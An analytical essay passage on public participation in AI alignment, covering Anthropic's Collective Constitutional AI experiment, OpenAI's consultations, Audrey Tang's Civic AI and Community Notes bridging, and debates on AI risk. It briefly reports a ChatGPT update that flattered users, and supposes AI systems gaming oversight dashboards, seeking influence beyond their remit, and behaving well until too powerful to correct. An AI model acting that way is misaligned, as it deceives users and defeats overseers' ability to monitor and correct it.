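Anthropic went further and trained a model on what the public had said. It already used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the constitution, replaces much of the work of human raters. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices supply the reward for further training. Anthropic's staff had compiled the principles themselves, from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow.

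Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 US adults to write the principles instead, in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). A survey company recruited participants to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis identified two opinion groups, but they agreed on most statements.

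The organisers had to use considerable judgement to turn the votes into a constitution. They removed statements that were irrelevant, repetitive, hateful or technically unworkable. They kept those with high group-informed consensus, merged similar ones and changed the wording from "The AI should..." to "Choose the response that...", the form the training method requires. They left out statements that divided the groups, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the public's constitution gives a model no guidance on what to do when Americans disagree.

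About half of the content of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and its principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution, keeping the method otherwise the same. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who chatted with them rated them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with the largest differences for disability and physical appearance. The models differed little on a test of political opinions. On contentious topics, the public's model more often recast the question positively where the other refused to answer.

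The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on public principles without making it less capable, which was uncertain beforehand. The result on bias is less surprising, because the public had asked for impartiality and the researchers measured a form of it. The experiment compared only one constitution from each source, so the difference could be due to public input or to the particular wording. Huang and Siddarth had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, and most of their co-authors worked at Anthropic, so the people who ran the consultation also evaluated it.

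Tang's part in this is hard to establish. As a minister, Tang visited OpenAI and had "very good conversations" with the team that later founded Anthropic. In October 2023, in *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örke*, Tang described the bias that Muslim users encounter in both companies' models, pointed out that most users are not American, and added, "So, we work with them." But the experiment asked only Americans. Tang is not listed as an author, and has since said that OpenAI and Anthropic ran their assemblies with the Collective Intelligence Project. The use of Polis and the non-profit's role are well documented, but they are stronger evidence that Anthropic is connected to a network Tang belongs to than that Tang advised the company.

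### What reached released models

The public's model was a research model, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This is the clearest case of public input changing a model that people used, though Anthropic decided which part of the public's constitution to adopt.

The current constitution drew less on public input. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic replaced the list of separate principles with long explanations of how Claude should act and why. Anthropic said it had sought comments from earlier Claude models and from experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, but it did not describe a public consultation like the one in 2023. The new format also makes the results of such a consultation harder to use, because Anthropic can no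 longer simply add a statement that wins a vote on Polis to a list of principles.

In January 2024, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for "collecting and encoding public input on model behavior" and to run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. In the spring of 2025, the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to Tang, OpenAI then promised to engage society "in a much more democratic fashion" to keep this from happening again.

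That August, OpenAI published *Collective alignment* (2025), which reported on a consultation about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to questions on which people's values differ, and to explain their rankings. It compared these rankings with the Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec, adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

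OpenAI's refusals are more informative than the agreement. Some participants wanted models to write tailored political content on request, which OpenAI rejected because it could allow individually targeted political persuasion on a large scale. Others wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed to do more work before allowing it. The first refusal is easy to defend, since the targets of propaganda have not consented to it, but it also shows that OpenAI had the last word, however many participants disagreed.

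### The charge of capture

Critics of such exercises argue that a developer can gain legitimacy from them without giving up any power, because it picks the question, recruits the participants and decides which of their answers count. OpenAI's grants covered how a model should behave, but not whether to build it, how fast or for whose profit. Anthropic and its partner removed statements and reworded the rest, and Anthropic alone decided what went into Claude. Either company can still say that the public helped to shape its models. Executives may be free to ignore the results even if the team that ran the consultation was sincere and careful.

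In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned against "participation washing", meaning claims of participation that hide how little say people had or the fact that they were doing work for the company. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and only the last involves a lasting relationship in which people share power. By this standard, the projects at OpenAI and Anthropic were consultations.

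*Going Public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) examines why companies rarely go further, based on interviews with 12 practitioners and experts about participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees believed in participation, but said that it was expensive, scattered across separate teams and hard to apply to a general-purpose model with no particular group of users. Companies also had little incentive to be open about it. The study found that labs took a piecemeal approach, which gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the labs. It predates the projects described here. One new principle in Claude 3 and some amendments to the Model Spec are only a modest improvement on what it found.

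Other critics focus on who controls the companies. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) cited Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, days after its board had dismissed him, as evidence that executives have the final say. Zhang's team had organised an assembly outside the labs, in which 40 US residents deliberated on high-risk AI for eight days. Such an assembly can choose its own questions, but no developer has to listen to it. More than a year later, *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) still described the rules for AI behaviour as the work of a small group behind closed doors, with Meta's internal guidelines as an example.

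OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism. In 2023 it named participation washing as a danger, asked applicants to guard against it and said that its programme should complement government regulation, not replace it. It also said that the results would not bind it, so OpenAI can hardly be accused of misleading participants about that. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues want developers to hand real decisions to democratic processes, and they regard Anthropic's experiment as an early step in a promising direction. Ovadya had some connection to OpenAI's programme, as the company thanked him in both of its grant announcements.

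There is also a good argument against making such results binding now. A thousand Americans have no obvious right to decide how a model treats users in Indonesia or Nigeria, and opinions that change from day to day are a poor basis for a fixed rule. If a binding rule proved harmful, the company would be accountable for it rather than the participants.

But Tang never asked OpenAI to obey the public, only to pre-commit to answering its most widely supported points, and a reasoned refusal would have been an answer. The case against binding results is therefore no excuse for failing to make this smaller promise. The labs' main projects compare with Tang's advice of 2023 as follows:

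| Tang's advice | OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Anthropic's experiment, 2023 | OpenAI's Model Spec consultation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an outside body run it | Ten outside teams, which OpenAI helped to select and paid | Anthropic and a non-profit partner | OpenAI |
| Choose participants by lot | Each team recruited its own | A survey sample matched to US adults | More than 1,000 recruits worldwide |
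| Promise in advance to answer the top points | Non-binding experiments | A test model trained on the results | Changes and refusals explained afterwards |

Anthropic made the best use of the results, because it trained a working model on a whole set of public principles and published the comparison. It has since done less to build on this, at least in its current constitution. OpenAI came closest to Tang's idea of a public answer in 2025, when it explained what it would not change. But it ran the consultation itself, used its own document as the starting point, and gave its reasons after seeing the results. A promise beforehand to respond would have been more demanding, because OpenAI would have had to address popular requests it might have preferred not to discuss.

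Neither company has tried the arrangement Tang and Zaremba discussed, in which an independent host puts the same questions to several developers. This would address more of the capture objection than a larger sample would, because no developer could choose the question or quietly drop an awkward answer. So far, people outside the labs have made suggestions and employees have decided which to accept.

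## The Collective Intelligence Project, RadicalxChange and Civic AI

In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project helped OpenAI and Anthropic consult the public and began working with Taiwan. Divya Siddarth, a political economist who had worked at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at DeepMind, founded the non-profit. That May, Tang's ministry joined its Alignment Assemblies project, hoping to tell policymakers and developers what people in Taiwan wanted from AI. Tang provided a government willing to run an assembly for a whole country. A 2023 TIME profile of Tang credits Tang and the non-profit jointly with introducing the assemblies. Taiwan also influenced the non-profit's work, since Polis, which it used for Anthropic's experiment, owed much of its reputation to Taiwan.

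Tang is now a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project and often cites two of its projects. Global Dialogues is a recurring survey that asks people in many countries what they want from AI. Weval is a website where community organisations publish their own tests of AI models. In a debate in late 2025 with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Tang described a model that wrongly diagnosed malnutrition because most of what it had learned about the local culture was stereotypes. According to the transcript on SayIt, an archive of public conversations, Tang said that models sometimes get worse on such local tests while improving on standard ones.

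The economist Glen Weyl founded RadicalxChange, a non-profit that promotes new rules for voting, markets and data. Tang sits on its board with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter, as RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026) indicates. Weyl is best known for quadratic voting, in which each person has a budget of points and *n* votes for the same option cost *n*² points. Taiwan used it in the Presidential Hackathon, an annual government contest for projects that improve public services. Each voter had 99 points and could, for example, cast nine votes for one project, four for another and one each for two more:

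$$9^2 + 4^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 81 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 99$$

Ten votes for the favourite would have taken 100 points, one more than anybody had. Because each extra vote takes more points than the last, people can show that they care strongly about something but must give up many points to do so. The rule works only if the organisers know who is voting, since nine fake accounts could cast one vote each, using 9 points in total instead of 81. In this case the idea went from Weyl to Taiwan, and Tang helped to show that a government could use it, although a voting rule is much easier to try in a contest than in a legislature.

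Tang and Weyl drew on each other's ideas in *Plurality*, the book they published in 2024. In a SayIt (2026) transcript, Tang presents plurality as the alternative to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent that controls the world. People involved with the book now also have roles in several AI organisations. Tang is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*) and a board member of ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools. ROOST and OpenAI launched gpt-oss-safeguard, a small model that a community can run on its own computers to apply its own rules, with citations to the relevant rule.

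Tang created fewer of these projects and methods than Tang's reputation suggests. Tang's creations include the network of participation officers in Taiwan's ministries and Civic AI, a project Tang started at Oxford with the researcher Caroline Green. Other people invented Polis, quadratic voting and alignment assemblies, and Tang made them known by using them in government and talking about the results.

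### The argument against top-down alignment

Tang made the political case for Civic AI in a November 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. A handful of companies choose the training data, set the objectives and decide what counts as aligned. They publish general principles such as "be helpful" but interpret and enforce them in private, and when a model goes wrong they patch it as they see fit. Tang thinks no small group can do this well for everybody, because values conflict and the right balance depends on the place. For instance, a model that gives great weight to free expression may also be easier to use for scams. Tang therefore argues that alignment has to be a continuing public process, in which the people affected notice problems and can have them fixed.

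The essay includes a chart from the study "Which Humans?", which shows that the further a population's culture is from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers to questions about values resemble that population's. This is good evidence that the models favour some cultures. But a company could respond by collecting better data and still making all the decisions itself, so the argument also needs the premise that people have a right to decide even where a company would guess correctly. Civic AI's answers to common questions make this premise explicit. Tang and Green hold that people have standing because the decisions affect their lives. If democracy were valuable only because it produces good decisions, an AI that produced better ones could replace it.

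In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya and colleagues argued that governments and companies, like AI, are powerful systems that need aligning with what people want, and they treated vTaiwan as a "local alignment system". The paper shows that people working on AI had taken up the Taiwanese example, but it came before Tang's own framework and so can't count as support for it.

Shapira was not persuaded that the problem is alignment being top-down. His example of an ideal was coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on it. Shapira asked what would be wrong with installing this if a developer specified it correctly. Tang replied that simulated copies of everyone might deliberate for billions of subjective years and reach conclusions that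 living people found alien. Tang prefers the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "coherent blended volition", in which people take part themselves and adjust to one another. Tang admits that this is slower, and Shapira had no strong objection to it if there was enough time.

### Community Notes as the model

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, is Tang's main example of a platform giving up some central control. Social media companies used to rely on central teams to write and enforce global rules. Tang argues that this failed, most tragically in Myanmar, where Facebook did not stop military disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya. With Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, an approach known as bridging.

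X publishes the algorithm. In its basic form, it predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the user tends to be. The software also infers from past ratings where each user stands on a scale of viewpoints, $f_u$, and how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale, $f_n$. It attributes any remaining approval to $i_n$, the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and uses that number to determine whether the note appears.

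Suppose 100 users are equally generous, with 90 at +1 and ten at −1, and the average rating is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. All of the 90 find one note helpful and none of the ten do. The equation fits these ratings with $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0$, so the note's 90% approval does not raise its rank. A second note that 70% of each side finds helpful has $f_n = 0$ and $i_n = 0.2$, and ranks higher. The real software also penalises large values, which would change the numbers slightly. Polis's group-informed consensus has much the same effect, but compares separate opinion groups instead of placing everyone on one scale.

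Civic AI reserves bridging for disagreements about values. It holds that questions of fact, where one side may simply be wrong, should not be settled by popularity. Its best example is same-sex marriage in Taiwan, where one side argued for the right of individuals to wed and the other was concerned with kinship between families. Deliberation showed that these were different questions, and it became possible to legalise the weddings without mandating the kinship ties.

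But Community Notes applies bridging to facts, because many notes correct false claims. If one side rejects an accurate correction, the note stays hidden, and most proposed notes never appear. Tang's favourite working example therefore breaks a rule that Tang's own project treats as essential, and the same method would be a risky way to decide what an AI model should say about vaccines.

Tang also wants developers to use bridging to train models. Reinforcement learning from community feedback would reward answers that people with opposing views both find reasonable. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Tang blames this sort of training for the flattery in a model update that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025, because it rewarded whatever one user liked at the moment.

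*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes how this could work for notes. Training would reward a model for notes with high predicted ratings and for new styles or framings, so that it would not just repeat what had already succeeded. The paper lists the method as a direction for research, but five months later, in the AI Frontiers essay, Tang overstated its status by including it among "tested tools already in use today". People on X can already ask an AI to draft a note and then rate and improve the draft, but this doesn't require training the model on their ratings. A model trained that way might also learn to write notes so vague that neither side could object.

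Tang (2026) extended the idea in *AI Referees Can Help*, which proposed public AI referees to move online arguments away from whose side people are on.

### The 6-Pack of Care

Tang and Green, in *6-Pack of Care*, draw on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's needs and relationships rather than from universal rules or total welfare. Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto divided care into four phases in 1990, and Aimee van Wynsberghe used these phases in 2013 to design care robots. Tang and Green turn them into questions about an AI system and the institution that runs it, and add two more:

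| Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | What do the people closest to a problem see that institutions miss? |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable, and what happens if they fail? |
| Competence | Does the system work in practice, and can it fail safely? |
| Responsiveness | Can the people affected contest a result and force a repair? |
| Solidarity | Do the surrounding rules reward cooperation and let people leave? |
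| Symbiosis | Does the system stay local, limited and easy to retire? |

Tang and Green set a good test for their own work when they write that the name of a principle "is decoration" if it doesn't change who can object, who must answer or what happens after a failure.

They want communities to run many small AI systems instead of depending on one large one. They call each one a Kami, after the local spirits of Japanese tradition. Each serves one place or group, which owns it and can inspect it, correct it or switch it off. An assembly would slowly set limits, including the conditions that trigger a pause, and the Kami could then act within them at machine speed. A contract would require the supplier to set money aside to compensate people if the system failed them.

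In the debate with Shapira, Tang's example of a Kami was the AI that Taiwan uses against scam advertisements. It recognises familiar scams and writes to the celebrity in the picture to ask whether the advertisement is genuine, so people need to report only new kinds of scam. This division of labour is sensible, but the system is a national defence against fraud, and Tang gave no indication that a community can switch it off.

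Civic AI supports its case for small systems partly by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no algorithm is best at every class of problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, so it is a weak reason to expect specialised models to beat general ones at the tasks people have. The better argument is that a system with one job is easier to check and replace. Civic AI concedes that someone can still use a specialised system for bad ends.

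The pieces of the programme are at very different stages:

| Part | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Community Notes on X, with similar systems on other platforms | Training models on community feedback |
| Community tests | Weval | Pausing a system automatically when it fails one |
| Local AI | Instructions for running a Kami on a laptop; gpt-oss-safeguard | Communities with enforceable control over the systems that affect them |
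| Public answers | Uncommon Ground, Tang's open-source tool; in one case 266 questions received written replies | Contracts with compensation set aside in advance |
| Freedom to leave | A Utah law on moving between social networks | The same right for AI services |

Installing the software is usually easier than giving a community control over it. A care home can install a small model in an afternoon, but its residents would need legal and financial power to suspend a system the local council had bought. Tang and Green acknowledge that local scope is "not proof of community control".

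Their framework has been received warmly so far, mainly by people already close to Tang. RadicalxChange reported that Buterin and Slaughter spoke at the Oxford launch in March 2026, and that Slaughter called the framework a revelatory use of care ethics. In a live Polis exercise there, participants broadly agreed on most statements but formed three camps, one of which wanted to slow AI down until institutions were ready.

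### Whether cooperative systems would survive

In a published dialogue with Tang, Plex, the online name of someone who has worked in AI safety for a decade, was mainly concerned that a town could run its own AI very well and still be helpless against a far more capable one built elsewhere. According to Plex and Tang, systems that devote fewer resources to looking after people will tend to outcompete those that devote more. A rule requiring them to look after people would not help much, because each would use as few resources as the rule allowed. Plex also doubts that a capable system would stay limited to its assigned community, since more influence is useful for almost any goal.

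Tang replied that once it was common knowledge that limited systems could offer better economic returns, investors would avoid unlimited ones, and building them would look as irresponsible as making Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Plex disagreed about the returns and said that good, cheap replacements for Freon had existed. Tang pointed out that countries committed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, before the alternatives were viable at scale, and that the deadline made companies develop them. Tang's argument about the history is stronger, but Plex is right on the larger point that nobody has restrained a technology of such economic and military importance. Detecting how far a company has loosened the limits on its AI is also much harder than detecting a banned chemical.

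Plex also feared that people would gradually lose control by handing over one decision after another for convenience. Tang suggested public dashboards that would show when AI systems were drifting away from what people wanted, for example by measuring polarisation. Plex thought these would help for a while, until the systems learned to make the numbers look good while things got worse. By the end, Plex still believed that strong AI agents would require an alignment theory that works at any level of capability. But Plex called Tang's work on coordination one of the most useful approaches, since it could help humanity find such a theory or agree to stop.

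Shapira objected because he expects AI systems to improve themselves so quickly that people will have no chance to learn from their mistakes. Tang accepted that such a takeoff was plausible, but expected smaller disasters first, and compared them to the SARS outbreak that prepared Taiwan for COVID-19. This hope is reasonable if the early failures are visible and resemble the later ones, but not if a system behaves well until it is too powerful to correct.

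Tang refused to estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity, calling it "Not a Number" because researchers can't see well enough inside current models. Tang proposes switching to designs that are easier to inspect, such as recurrent networks, which carry a limited memory from one step to the next instead of looking back over the whole text. A limited memory bounds how much a model can carry forward, but researchers would still have to work out what the model does with it. Tang put the chance of matching the best models within two years without the current design at about even. Tang also conceded that if humanity knows of safer designs and doesn't adopt them, "we're certainly doomed".

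Tang and Green write that Civic AI complements the safety work on frontier models and "does not solve the control problem from inside a frontier model". The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* likewise calls existing technical methods indispensable. If someone builds an unlimited superintelligence anyway, Civic AI's proponents expect a world of many local systems to be more resilient than one with a single point of failure. That resilience depends on how different the systems are. A thousand Kami built on the same few open models could share the same flaws, and OpenAI made the local model that Tang praised to Shapira.

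Tang has since turned to the speed of frontier AI development. In late 2025, Tang told Shapira that an international off switch for AI was "a defensible policy position, but it's not a probable" one. By September 2026, several heads of AI companies had publicly agreed that the frontier needed pacing. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) then proposed a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help those leaders pace it. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang favoured moving computing power from unknown territory to uses known to be safe, such as translation, rather than slowing everything down.

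Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but players will stop if they expect others to. Rivals therefore need assurance more than coercion. Independent evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, but they would not convince a rival government if the companies engaged them and set the risk thresholds.

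This works only if a shared slowdown is worth more to each company than racing ahead while the others wait. If the lead is worth more, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, and trust alone won't stop the race. Landemore and Tang think the lead is worth less because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Plex thinks companies will see larger profits in systems with fewer limits, at least until it is too late. Technical research on how dangerous these systems are could bring the companies closer to Landemore and Tang's view, and an assembly could help make the findings credible across borders. Engineers would still have to find out whether a given model can be controlled.
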